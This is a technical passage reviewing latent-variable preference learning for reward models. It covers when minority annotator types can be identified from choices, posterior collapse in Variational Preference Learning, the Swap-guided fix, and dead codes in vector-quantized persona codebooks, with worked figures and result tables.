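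These gains are also small compared with the rest of the loss. If annotators err on 10% of agreed pairs too, a single-reward model's loss in the 5% case is about 2.7 nats per annotator, and a separate code for the minority would lower it by about 0.3%. Over 1,500 annotators, the total gain is 11 nats for a 5% minority and 1 nat for a 1% minority of 15 people, an amount that a model with billions of parameters can easily gain by fitting noise.

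A low penalty weight makes separation easier, but it can also reward codes that contain nothing about the person. When n = 1 and β is below 1, separate codes raise the objective by d(1−β)H(p), only because the encoder passes the decoder the choice that the decoder has to predict. Latent Preference Coding used a weight of 0.05, and its posterior network sees one comparison at a time. Active codes in such a model could be recording only which response won.

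### What one choice per person can reveal

The zero at n = 1 reflects a limit in the data that no training method can remove. Chidambaram and colleagues prove a version of this limit for a model in which each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features φ, such as a response's relevance or style, so that r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y). The weights w differ between people, and the aim is to recover their distribution across the population.

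Their counterexample is a population in which half the people have weights w and the other half have −w. Write t for the difference between the two responses' rewards under w. Someone picked at random then chooses the first response with probability

$$\tfrac12\sigma(t) + \tfrac12\sigma(-t) = \tfrac12$$

for every pair of responses and every w. Two camps with exactly opposite tastes therefore produce the same data as a population with no preferences, even with infinitely many annotators who each make one choice.

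The same algebra applies to a small minority. If 95% of people have weights w and 5% have −w, the probability is 0.05 + 0.9σ(t). A population in which 90% have weights w and 10% choose at random gives the same expression. So a developer who has only one choice from each person can't tell a minority with opposite preferences from twice as many people who choose at random.

Asking for a favourite among *three* responses breaks the tie. Take three responses whose rewards under w are 2, 0 and −2. In the evenly split population, most people go for one of the extremes, and only 12% choose the middle response. In the indifferent population, 33% do. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics, by Fox and colleagues (2012), which shows that this works in general. With infinitely many people and one choice each from three or more options, the data determine the whole distribution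 of w. The theorem requires that

- the reward is linear in known features
- those features vary over a region around zero
- the weights are independent of which prompts and responses a person sees
- the moments of the distribution of w don't grow too fast, a condition that most common distributions satisfy.

The theorem guarantees a difference, but the difference may be small. In the three-response example, the middle response gets 11.7% of choices when 5% of people hold opposite preferences and 13.9% when 10% are indifferent. Separating these two cases by two standard errors would take roughly a thousand annotators answering that one question.

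Another way to identify a small group is to collect many pairwise choices from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's weights can be recovered from choice probabilities on enough sufficiently different pairs, but the number of pairs has to grow with the number of features, which is very large for a realistic reward model. They also say more broadly that no finite number of pairwise choices per person is enough. That is true of recovering an arbitrary distribution of weights, but separating a few types is much easier. For example, if t = 2 and people answer the same question twice, members of the two opposite camps repeat their answer 79% of the time, while indifferent people repeat theirs 50% of the time.

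*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this observation without assuming linear rewards. It shows that an anonymous 50/50 split could also come from people who would rather have called it a tie but had to pick. Asking the same annotators the same question repeatedly identifies how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. If the two choices are coded as +1 and −1, half the variance of people's average answers equals the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. To detect hidden ties, developers also have to let annotators abstain.

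For a 5% minority with 10% noise, two people would disagree on a disputed pair 24% of the time, and one person would contradict their earlier answer 18% of the time. For a 1% minority, the figures are 19.3% and 18%, a difference only a large survey could detect. The theorem also assumes that the two answers are independent given the person's type. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, noise would look like a lasting preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested the theory only on synthetic data built to match it.

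### Does the algorithm find what the theory allows?

Chidambaram and colleagues' EM algorithm can accept three-way choices if we change only the pairwise choice probability, replacing it with the probability of picking the favourite from all three responses. They tested this version in the experiment with three artificial personalities and one choice per annotator. The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly.

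| Method | First personality (30%) | Its opposite (30%) | Third personality (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single DPO model | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM, two options | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate models with true type labels | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Adding a third option helped the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but closed less than a third of the gap to the models with true labels. The third personality did slightly worse. Identification results assume infinitely many annotators and a perfect fit, and this experiment had neither. Its smallest type had a 30% share, so it also doesn't show whether three-way choices would help a model recover a type held by 2% or 5%.

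The developer must also choose the number of types, K. Chidambaram and colleagues choose it with a validation set that contains data from every group, and they use K = 4 for both of their datasets, although the personality data contain only three types. A developer who doesn't know that a minority exists can't make sure that the validation set includes it, and if the set leaves it out, a code that helps only that minority would look useless.

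Their second algorithm combines the K models into one policy for users whose type is unknown. It defines each group's regret as the expected reward the group loses compared with its own best policy, then repeatedly gives more training weight to the groups with the highest regret. On the opinion-poll data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single DPO model and 3.54 for sampling from the K models at random. The corresponding figures on the personality data were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. However, the algorithm uses only the groups that EM found. If EM has merged a minority with the majority, the minority has no regret term of its own, so the algorithm does not protect it.

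### When users must differ from one another

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies an easier problem in which each choice is labeled with the user who made it. Each user's reward is again a weighted sum of features, w_i·φ(x, y), but the model must learn both the shared features φ and each user's weights w_i. Kang asks how much total reward users lose over many interactions because the model's top-ranked response for them isn't the one they like best.

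The answer depends on how the users' weights are spread. If every user ignores a certain feature, their choices reveal nothing about it, and the model can represent it wrongly without any effect on its predictions. Kang's diversity condition requires the users' weights, taken together, to cover every direction in which a mistake in φ could change someone's best response. The condition holds, for example, when the matrix

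$$G = \mathbb{E}_i\big[w_i w_i^\top\big]$$

has full rank. When it holds, a simple learner that refits its model to all the data after each choice has a bounded total loss, however long it runs. When it fails, every learner in a broad class has, in the worst case, a total loss that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Kang describes the condition as necessary and sufficient, but it is necessary only for this best possible rate. If the total loss grows logarithmically, the average loss per round still approaches zero. The proof also assumes a fixed, finite set of users, a true reward function that the model can represent exactly, and a best response for each user that beats the runner-up by a fixed margin. Kang's online simulation used ten users and an instance that met the condition, so it doesn't test what happens when diversity fails. In that simulation, the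 loss levelled off early in the 400,000 rounds.

Whether G has full rank doesn't depend on how common each type is. If the majority cares only about accuracy and a minority cares only about tone, G has full rank in those two dimensions for any minority share p above zero. But the share does affect how fast the model learns. When only the minority's choices carry information about tone, the average loss from getting tone wrong shrinks in proportion to p, and the form of Kang's bound suggests that the guarantee weakens roughly as 1/p².

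The result also suggests that two kinds of minority face different difficulties. If a minority wants the opposite of what the majority wants, the model can learn the relevant features from the majority's choices, and only the sign of the weights differs. But Chidambaram and colleagues' counterexample shows that this kind of minority is the hardest to detect from single anonymous choices. If a minority cares about something the majority ignores, the model has to learn the relevant features from the minority's own data. Kang's theorem assumes known user identities, which make codes unnecessary, so it doesn't cover the step at which a latent preference model might merge either minority with the majority.

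### Why a useful latent variable can still go unused

Training may end without separate codes even when they would raise the ELBO. Researchers have proposed several explanations for posterior collapse in variational autoencoders, which use the same objective to compress and generate images or text. None of the work below used preference data, so applying it to annotators is an inference.

*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, Blei and Cunningham, 2023) traces collapse to the model and the data. It proves that the exact posterior over z equals the prior if and only if the fitted model gives the data the same probability for every value of z. This follows directly from Bayes' rule, because data that are equally likely under every value of z provide no evidence for one value over another.

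Their main example has 5,000 data points in two well-separated clusters and a model with two codes. The model's decoder is flexible enough to reproduce both clusters without using the codes. One solution assigns a different code to each cluster. In another, both codes describe the entire dataset, so the code carries no information. The two solutions have the same likelihood, so training does not favor the informative one.

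Preference data with one choice per annotator produce this kind of tie. A second disputed choice from the same annotator breaks the tie, so on this account a model trained on several choices per annotator should not have a collapsed optimum, unless the decoder can infer the type in another way. For example, if the prompt includes the user's earlier conversations, the decoder may infer the user's preferences from those and ignore z. The latent variable would then collapse without necessarily harming anyone.

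Wang and colleagues' theorem covers the collapse of the whole latent variable. It doesn't rule out merging, because the latent variable is identifiable if the codes capture any difference between annotators. Their remedy, a decoder guaranteed to give different outputs for different values of z, prevents posterior collapse by construction but doesn't determine which differences between people the codes represent. Wang and colleagues also note that the theorem doesn't cover cases where the exact posterior is informative but the encoder's approximation collapses.

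*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for linear models, the ELBO has no local maxima that the likelihood itself lacks, although collapse is usually blamed on the ELBO's information penalty. Collapse depends instead on how much random variation the model assumes in each observation. If that setting is too high, the model attributes real patterns to noise, and the collapsed solution becomes stable. A pattern survives only if it accounts for more variance than the assumed noise.

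They found a similar effect in non-linear models of handwritten digits with 200 latent dimensions. With the assumed noise variance fixed at 10, about 90% of the dimensions collapsed, compared with 3% at 0.1. Letting the model learn the noise level helped only partly, because the result still depended on the starting value. Runs that started at 10 and at 0.001 ended with similar noise levels, 1.3 and 1.2, but 74% of the dimensions collapsed in the first and 27% in the second.

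Lucas and colleagues point out that raising the assumed noise has the same effect on training as raising β, so the threshold for β in the worked case is the equivalent of their threshold for preference data. This threshold implies that the types explaining the least variation in choices should disappear first. For a given difference in preferences, the variation explained by a group with share p is proportional to p(1−p), so a 5% minority explains only 19% as much variation as an even split. As noise or β increases, the smallest groups should therefore merge first, and lowering β should bring them back in reverse order.

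*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) traces posterior collapse to the early stages of training. The encoder must approximate a posterior that keeps changing as the decoder learns. While the encoder is still inaccurate, z is mostly noise to the decoder, which learns to ignore it. Training then no longer pushes the encoder to improve. The paper's remedy is to train the encoder more before each decoder update. According to the summary of this work in *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020), the encoder always collapses well before the exact posterior does.

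On this account, a minority could lose its code even when the data would support one. In the worked case, a model that has merged the types stays stuck, as EM does when its components are identical, until random variation starts to separate the codes. With a 5% minority, fewer than 1% of annotators are minority members who make two or more disputed choices, so a typical batch of a few dozen annotators would contain nobody whose choices could help separate the codes.

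A comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that each explanation is partly right. On Yahoo text, a standard model had no active latent dimensions. Extra encoder training raised the share of active dimensions to 30%, reducing β to 0.2 raised it to 50%, and an identifiable decoder raised it to 80%. The models' fit to held-out text hardly changed, with log-likelihoods between −518.6 and −524.4. Lucas and colleagues provide some evidence that early training isn't the only cause. A common remedy is to start the penalty at zero and increase it gradually, but they found that collapse typically returned once the penalty reached full strength.

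Experiments on preference models could help separate these explanations. If the encoder lags, extra encoder updates should recover a minority's code from the same data, whereas if the choices don't identify the type, only more choices per annotator or three-way comparisons should help. The EM algorithm gives a cleaner test because it has no encoder. If EM started from several different clusterings and merged a minority every time, a lagging encoder could not be the cause.

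## Has a latent variable been seen to go unused in preference learning?

The latent variable was inactive in all 18 runs of the main experiment by Kim and Kim, who trained Variational Preference Learning (VPL) on simulated annotators of four preference types. The model predicted choices no better than a single-reward model, although a modified version trained on the same data did several points better. The four types appear to have been equally common, so the runs show that a model can lose all information about types, but not that it loses rare types first.

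### How VPL works, and where it worked

In VPL, a pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a vector. For each of an annotator's recorded choices, a small network combines the vectors of the chosen and rejected responses. A self-attention layer then merges the results into a mean μ and a variance σ² for every dimension of the latent variable z. These define a Gaussian distribution, from which the model draws

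$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The decoder joins z to the vector of a new response and outputs a score. To personalise the model for a new user, a developer asks the user for a few choices and runs the encoder on them, with no retraining.

Poddar and colleagues tested this on two datasets they built, because no large dataset of realistic, conflicting preferences existed. For one of them, Pets, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Two simulated preference types both rank birds first and rabbits last, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs, so they disagree on only one of the six pairs of animals.

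The other dataset, UltraFeedback-P, reuses GPT-4's scores for responses in UltraFeedback. Each simulated annotator cares about one attribute and picks whichever response scored higher on it. In the two-type version, some annotators care about helpfulness and the others care about honesty. The four-type version adds instruction-following and truthfulness. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all types agreed, leaving about 4,000 pairs per type in the two-type version and 7,500 in the four-type version.

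The table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

| Data | Single-reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs only | 63.3 | 100 |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | 53.5 | 61.5 |

With Llama2-7B and two types, the scores were 47.2% and 76.4%, from a single run. VPL clearly used the latent variable in these experiments. When Poddar and colleagues flipped half of the answers given to the encoder, which removed any information about the annotator, VPL's accuracy fell to the single-reward level.

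But the conditions favoured use of the latent variable. In the two-type data, the types disagree on every pair and the annotators never make mistakes, so one choice is enough to identify a type. In Pets, the encoder received only choices between dogs and cats, which identify the type just as well. For UltraFeedback-P, the penalty weight β was zero, so training did not penalise the model for putting information into z.

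VPL's 61.5% with four types still left a lot of room for improvement. When Poddar and colleagues kept only the annotators who care about honesty, an ordinary single-reward model reached 77.0%. If the other three types are about as predictable, VPL closed only a third of the gap between ignoring annotators' types and knowing them.

### The collapse on harder data

Kim and Kim repeated the experiment with two newer models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the encoder up to eight choices per annotator, tried three penalty weights, and ran each setting with three random seeds. They also tested their own modification, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL). Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent, then the percentage of the 1,024 latent dimensions that were active, meaning that the variance of μ across annotators was above 0.005.

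| Model and β | VPL, two types | SPL, two types | VPL, four types | SPL, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.04 / 0 | 62.59 / 73 | 56.91 / 0 | 61.52 / 77 |
| 3B, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 62.37 / 88 | 63.28 / 93 | 57.03 / 0 | 61.56 / 82 |
| 3B, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 62.29 / 14 | 62.69 / 70 | 57.00 / 0 | 61.62 / 77 |
| 8B, 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.46 / 0 | 63.58 / 92 | 57.25 / 0 | 61.92 / 94 |
| 8B, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 62.66 / 91 | 63.71 / 97 | 57.14 / 0 | 62.21 / 96 |
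| 8B, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 62.54 / 91 | 63.43 / 90 | 57.18 / 0 | 62.46 / 86 |

Single-reward models scored 62.25% (3B) and 62.59% (8B) with two types, and 57.07% and 57.40% with four. With four types, VPL was level with these models, which have no latent variable, while SPL was 4 to 5 points better. The four-type test set has 12,084 samples, so the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.45 points, and SPL's lead is far too large to be chance. That lead shows that the annotators' choices contained usable information about their types, which VPL failed to use.

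Two further checks support this reading. Kim and Kim replaced each annotator's z with random noise from the prior, and VPL's predictions hardly changed. They also tracked the encoder's output during training. At first μ and log σ² carried some signal, but both soon drifted to about zero, their values under the prior.

The other check, the swap experiment, used Pets. Kim and Kim reversed every one of an annotator's choices to create a fictitious annotator with opposite tastes, then ran the encoder on both records. With the 3B model, μ changed sign and σ stayed the same. With the 8B model, the encoder gave the same μ and σ for both records.

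The 8B result on Pets is odd, however, because VPL's accuracy there was 75.3%, compared with 60.7% for the single-reward model, and a latent variable that carried no information could not produce that advantage. The two results may conflict because the swap experiment and the accuracy table used different runs. The paper's list of settings gives a penalty weight of 10⁻⁴ for Pets, but the accuracy comparison fixes it at 3 × 10⁻⁶. The Pets evidence for the 8B model is therefore weaker than the four-type evidence, where accuracy and active units agree.

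### Why VPL worked in one study and not in the other

Both studies call their data UltraFeedback-P, but Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which the types agreed, and Kim and Kim seem not to have. If two equally common types disagree on every pair, a single-reward model is right half the time, as Poddar and colleagues' model was. Kim and Kim's single-reward models reached 62% with two types, which would be impossible unless the types agreed on many of the pairs. Their training sets also contain exactly 27,818 samples per type in both the two-type and the four-type version, whereas removing agreed pairs would normally leave different numbers.

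If so, the encoder would have found it much harder to infer an annotator's type, because many of the annotator's choices would reveal nothing about it, as in the earlier worked case. That would explain why VPL gained 25 points in one study and nothing in the other. But the studies also used different language models and penalty weights, and nobody appears to have varied the share of disputed pairs while holding everything else fixed.

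### An active latent can still be useless

The two-type results show a different kind of failure, in which VPL had active dimensions but its accuracy was within 0.12 points of the single-reward model's. This happened in all four settings where VPL had active dimensions. With the 3B model at β = 3 × 10⁻⁶, for example, 88% of VPL's dimensions were active, but it got only about seven more of the 6,042 predictions right than the single-reward model did.

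The same thing happened with four preference types when Kim and Kim gave the encoder only two to four choices per annotator. The share of VPL's dimensions that were active rose from zero to 31%, but VPL scored 56.92%, almost the same as the single-reward model's 56.94%.

Annotators in these experiments answered different questions, so μ could vary with the questions they got and contain nothing about their preferences. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't examine what the active dimensions encoded. Counting active dimensions can reveal a dead latent variable, but not whether an active one is useful. With two types, even SPL gained only about one point over the single-reward model, although over 90% of its dimensions were active.

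### The penalty was too small to be the whole cause

An over-strong information penalty, the usual explanation for posterior collapse, doesn't fit these results well. Identifying one of four equally common types takes ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, of information. At the smallest penalty weight that costs

$$3 \times 10^{-7} \times 1.39 \approx 4 \times 10^{-7} \text{ nats}$$

so almost any improvement in prediction would have paid for it. SPL's 61.5% at the same weight shows that an improvement was available. The actual penalty was probably smaller still, because Kim and Kim raised it gradually from zero on a 10,000-step cycle. At their listed batch size, a four-type run has only about 3,500 steps and would end before the penalty reached full strength.

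The two-type results are even harder to explain by an over-strong penalty. VPL had no active dimensions with either model at the smallest penalty weight, but had some at the two larger weights. If the penalty were the main cause, the pattern should be reversed.

A weak penalty can still complete a collapse that something else has started. Once the decoder ignores z, nothing else in the objective counteracts the penalty, so even a very small one will eventually pull the encoder's output to the prior. Kim and Kim recorded some signal early in training that later faded to none. This fits both this account and the earlier explanation, in which the decoder learns to ignore z while the encoder is still inaccurate.

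Kim and Kim give two reasons why z can go unused. First, choices about complex text are noisy and hard to compress, which makes z unstable early in training. Second, the decoder can predict many choices from the prompt and responses alone, so it may quickly match a single-reward model, and the remaining gain from z may be too small for training to pick up.

They also describe sparse data as a condition for collapse, but their experiment gives this little support, since VPL had more active dimensions when each annotator made fewer choices. The most useful missing experiment is a run with β = 0, which removes the penalty and is the setting Poddar and colleagues used for UltraFeedback-P. If VPL still left z unused on the harder data, we could rule out the penalty as a necessary cause.

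### How SPL keeps the latent in use

SPL builds on the pattern from the swap experiment. When VPL worked, reversing an annotator's choices reversed μ and left σ alone, so Kim and Kim train the encoder to behave that way. They add a guidance loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac12\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \eta\,\tfrac12\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

where ℓ = log σ², the subscript marks the encoder's output for the reversed choices, and η = 0.1. The loss is zero when the two means point in opposite directions and the two log-variances point in the same direction.

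The next part changes the shape of the distribution. A Gaussian has a single peak, which may be a poor description of an annotator who could belong to any of several types. SPL therefore passes z through an inverse autoregressive flow, a series of invertible transformations that can bend a Gaussian into a more complicated shape. The encoder produces an extra summary vector c of the annotator's choices, and SPL splits it in two:

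$$c_d = \tfrac12(c - c_{\text{swap}}), \qquad c_s = \tfrac12(c + c_{\text{swap}})$$

Reversing the choices flips the sign of c_d and leaves c_s unchanged. Each step of the flow then shifts z by an amount that depends on c_d and scales it by an amount that depends on c_s:

$$z_k = m_k(z_{k-1}, c_d) + s_k(z_{k-1}, c_s) \odot z_{k-1}$$

An ordinary flow would use all of c for both, which mixes the annotator's direction of preference with background information such as the subject of the questions. Kim and Kim use two steps. With the 8B model and four types, one step gave 60.58%, two steps gave 62.21%, and four steps gave 61.92%.

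The last part concerns the decoder. VPL attaches z to the response's vector and leaves the network to learn how to use it. SPL uses z to rescale and shift every dimension of that vector, a method Kim and Kim call adaptive latent conditioning. This is meant to give z a large effect when the annotator's preferences are clear and a small one when they aren't.

They tested the parts separately and together, again with the 8B model and four types.

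| Parts in use | Accuracy (%) | Active units (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance loss | 57.18 | 0 |
| Conditioning | 56.95 | 0 |
| Guidance loss and conditioning | 56.87 | 0 |
| Flow | 59.10 | 11 |
| Flow and guidance loss | 62.14 | 94 |
| Flow and conditioning | 62.08 | 93 |
| All three | 62.21 | 96 |

No combination without the flow had any effect. The flow alone helped a little, and adding either of the other parts raised performance almost to that of the full method. With this model, the guidance loss that gives the method its name adds only 0.13 points when the other two parts are present.

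The guidance loss matters much more on the 3B model. Removing it from the full method cut accuracy from 61.56% to 58.53%, even though 79% of dimensions stayed active. Adding it to plain VPL activated 46% of dimensions, compared with none on the 8B model, but raised accuracy by only half a point. The paper doesn't explain why the two models differ.

The guidance loss makes the encoder respond to the direction of choices, which is necessary for separating types but doesn't guarantee it. This is plausibly why the loss fails on its own. Suppose the encoder detects something that all real annotators share, such as a dislike of obviously bad answers, and gives every real annotator the same mean, v, and every reversed annotator −v. The loss on the means would then be zero, but z would not distinguish one real annotator from another.

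SPL's robustness to noise came mainly from the conditioning. When Kim and Kim reversed 25% of preference pairs in the four-type data, SPL scored 61.41% with the 3B model. Without the conditioning, it scored 58.08%, although it had almost as many active dimensions (80% against 83%). SPL's advantage over the single-reward model also depends on having enough choices from each annotator. With two to four choices per annotator, the advantage was only 1.2 points.

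### The missing minority

Kim and Kim write that a collapsed model ignores minority preferences. That follows if a minority exists, but their experiment doesn't seem to contain one. The sizes of the training and test sets are both divisible by the number of types, which strongly suggests that every type had the same number of annotators. The paper reports only average accuracy, so it's also unclear whether some types lost more accuracy than others. That could happen even if the types are the same size. For instance, if honesty and truthfulness usually favour the same response, annotators who care about something else would be outvoted more often.

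Poddar and colleagues do describe their datasets as imbalanced, and say that single-reward models sometimes beat chance by fitting the majority. For the two-type version of UltraFeedback-P this is hard to believe, given a single-reward accuracy of 49.8% on data where every pair is disputed. For Pets it fits the numbers well. If the six comparisons were equally common, a model that was right on the five agreed ones and sided with the majority on dogs and cats would score

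$$\tfrac56 + \tfrac16 m$$

where m is the majority's share. The reported 94.9% gives m ≈ 0.70. On this reading VPL's 100% means that it fully separated a minority type of about 30%, which is the closest thing to a positive minority result in either study. The description of how they built the dataset doesn't mention such a split, however, and the task was about as easy as it could be, with one revealing question and no noise.

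One of their robot simulations is similar. Five simulated annotators each ranked five places in a home where a robot might leave a bowl. Most of them put the desk first, and the single-reward model learned to prefer the desk. VPL recovered all five rankings. But with only five annotators, no ranking was rare, and the model scored five fixed locations rather than open-ended text.

The simulated annotators in UltraFeedback-P are also much simpler than real ones. Each applies one criterion consistently, and GPT-4 supplies all the scores. Real annotators weigh several criteria and change their minds, which should make types harder to infer. But they may also differ more sharply than GPT-4's helpfulness and honesty scores do, so the results could understate or overstate collapse with real people. Finally, both studies used continuous latent variables, so they don't test whether discrete models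 collapse in the same way.

### Later reports of collapse

Several later papers mention collapse in VPL, but none is a clean replication. The breakdown in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, described earlier, was numerical and observed with one random seed.

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* comes closer to showing an unused latent variable. It trains VPL in a federated setting, where each client's data stay on the client's device. Half of the clients had only helpfulness comparisons, and the other half had only harmlessness comparisons. In plots of the latent space, the two groups stayed mixed throughout training, which the paper calls posterior collapse.

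The paper's scores don't fit the description of a collapsed model. With ten clients and the Qwen-2 0.5B model, a GPT-4 judge preferred the supposedly collapsed model's responses to those of an untuned baseline 62% of the time for helpfulness and 85% for harmlessness. The best single-reward methods reached 49% and 77%. If the latent variable carried no information, something else must have produced the advantage over those methods.

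In a separate test on clients that the model had not trained on, plain VPL's helpfulness score fell from 56% to 49%, close to the single-reward methods' 47–48%, and its harmlessness score fell from 84% to 75%, below theirs. It seems more likely that the latent variable works for familiar clients but fails to generalise than that the decoder ignores it. At most 30 responses were judged at a time, so small differences mean little.

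By October 2026, *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) could refer to posterior collapse as a known failure of VPL. The researchers added Kim and Kim's guidance loss to a VPL-style model with 32 latent dimensions and trained it on answers from US and UK respondents to the World Values Survey. The model predicted withheld answers 8.7 points more accurately with each respondent's own latent variable than with someone else's, swapped in as a control. A latent variable can therefore carry usable information about real people, at least when each has answered about 130 questions.

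This is encouraging for VPL-style models, but it doesn't show that the guidance loss prevented a collapse, because the main comparisons don't include the same model without that loss. The data are also easier in one respect, because answers to survey questions about values reveal those values more directly than choices between two chatbot responses do.

Xu and colleagues also report results for minority views. They used latent variables to steer a language model's written opinions on PrimeX, a survey of 858 people in the US, and a second model judged which side each text took. Personalisation raised agreement with the respondents' own answers by 1.2 points overall. It lowered agreement by 2.1 points in the 61% of cases where the respondent held the majority view, so agreement on minority views must have risen by about 6 points. But a minority view here is an unpopular answer to one question,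 and most people hold a few of those, so the respondents who gave such answers need not form a preference type. The result doesn't show whether the latent variable would separate a small group whose members consistently disagree with everyone else.

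## Do preference codebooks fall out of use, and does it matter?

Most of a preference codebook can fall out of use even when the annotators are real people. *EpiPersona* reports that usage of a 256-code codebook often dropped below 10% without a loss term that rewards even use of the codes. But the model predicted choices about as well with 32 codes as with 512, so unused codes are weak evidence that the model serves anyone worse. Full usage is also weak evidence that minority types are preserved, because a minority type can share its codes with the majority even when every code is in use.

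### How vector quantization assigns a code

Most learned codebooks descend from the VQ-VAE, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* to compress images, audio and video. An encoder turns the input into a vector h, and the model replaces h with the nearest code in the codebook:

$$k^* = \arg\min_k \|h - e_k\|^2, \qquad z = e_{k^*}$$

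The decoder receives only this code. In a preference model, the input would be a person's past choices, and the decoder would use the code to score new responses.

The replacement step blocks ordinary training. A tiny change in h usually leaves the nearest code the same, so the gradient through this step is zero almost everywhere. The VQ-VAE gets around this with the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient of the decoder's loss with respect to the code and applies it to h. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that this gradient is biased but works in practice. *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) explains that it is accurate only when h stays close to its code.

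The gradient skips the codes themselves, so they need a loss term of their own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \|\text{sg}[h] - e_{k^*}\|^2 + \kappa\,\|h - \text{sg}[e_{k^*}]\|^2$$

The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means the optimiser treats the bracketed term as a constant. The first term trains the encoder and decoder to predict well, and the second pulls the selected code towards h. The third, called the commitment loss, pulls h towards the selected code. Without it, the encoder's outputs can grow without limit, according to *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019). Van den Oord and colleagues set κ to 0.25 and got similar results with values from 0.1 to 2.0.

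Many later models, including EpiPersona, replace the second term with moving averages. For each code, the model tracks how many encoder outputs select it, N, and the sum of those outputs, m:

$$N_k \leftarrow \gamma N_k + (1-\gamma)\,n_k, \qquad m_k \leftarrow \gamma m_k + (1-\gamma)\!\!\sum_{i:\,k_i^*=k}\!\! h_i, \qquad e_k = \frac{m_k}{N_k}$$

Here n_k is the number of outputs in the current batch that select code k, and γ is a number just below 1, such as 0.99. Each code drifts towards the average of the outputs that have recently selected it.

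### How a code dies

Both rules move only the selected codes. An unselected code does not appear in the second loss term, and with moving averages its N and m both shrink by the factor γ, so their ratio stays the same. The code therefore stays in place while the encoder keeps changing, and it may become what researchers call a dead code, one that is never again the nearest to any encoder output.

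In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu and colleagues argue that this mismatch is the root cause of codebook collapse. A one-dimensional example shows what the mismatch could do to a minority type. Suppose the encoder places majority annotators near 0 and minority annotators near 2, with a code at each point. During a stretch of training with few minority annotators, all the encoder's outputs shift down by 3, but only the majority's code moves with them, to −3. Minority annotators are now near −1, which is 2 away from the majority's code but 3 away from their own, still at 2. They get the majority's code, although the encoder separates the two types as clearly as before.

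Unused, or dead, codes were an early problem in image and audio models. Jukebox, a music generator from 2020, and SoundStream, an audio compressor from 2021, reset these codes to vectors that the encoder was currently producing. Without such a repair, the problem can still be severe. *NSVQ* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard image model trained on ImageNet used 1.4% of its 65,536 codes, or about 900. A version with moving averages used 4.5%.

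They tested the proposed cause by training the encoder at learning rates from a tenth of the normal value to ten times it. In an unprotected model, higher rates made more outputs switch codes, code usage collapsed and the images got drastically worse. They then added two protections, which moved codes towards nearby outputs even if those codes weren't selected, and replaced idle codes. The encoder still moved more at high learning rates, but usage and image quality barely changed. Usage also fell when they placed the codes at the cluster centres of an already trained encoder's outputs and resumed training, so bad starting positions weren't the explanation.

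Collapse can also cause further collapse. When fewer codes are in use, encoder outputs lie further from the nearest one, which makes the straight-through gradient less accurate. The encoder's updates then become more erratic, and more codes fall out of use.

Nobody appears to have run these tests on preference data, but a code for a rare type should be more likely to fall out of use than a code for a common one. With eight annotators per batch, a type held by 5% of people is missing from 66% of batches, and a type held by 1% is missing from 92%. A code used only by the rarer type would be selected about once every 13 updates on average, while the encoder changes at every update. Larger batches should help, and *Beyond Stationarity* found that they improved image reconstruction.

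### Persona codes from real annotators

*EpiPersona* tries to separate a person's lasting traits from the circumstances of a particular conversation. For each past comparison, a language model receives the conversation, the chosen and rejected responses, and a prompt to identify the stable preference that would explain the choice. It outputs a vector instead of a written answer. The system packs these vectors into windows, projects each window into a shared space and replaces it with the nearest code. Each person therefore gets a set of codes, which can partly overlap with another person's.

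One version, EpiPersona-A, uses the codes to write a description of what the person would want in the current conversation. A second language model then uses the description to predict which of two responses the person chose. The other version, EpiPersona-B, scores the responses directly with a Bradley-Terry reward model.

The data come from PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots, often about values and controversial subjects, and from Arena, where users compare responses from two anonymous models. Nobody in the test sets appears in the training sets. The datasets are small. PRISM has 4,192 past comparisons for training and its codebook has 256 codes, so there are about 16 comparisons per code. Arena has 202 past comparisons and 64 codes, or about three per code.

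The table gives the percentage of choices that EpiPersona-B and two other models predicted correctly, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

| Model | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-reward model | 56.6 | 57.1 | 51.9 | 54.1 |
| Variational Preference Learning | 58.3 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 54.9 |
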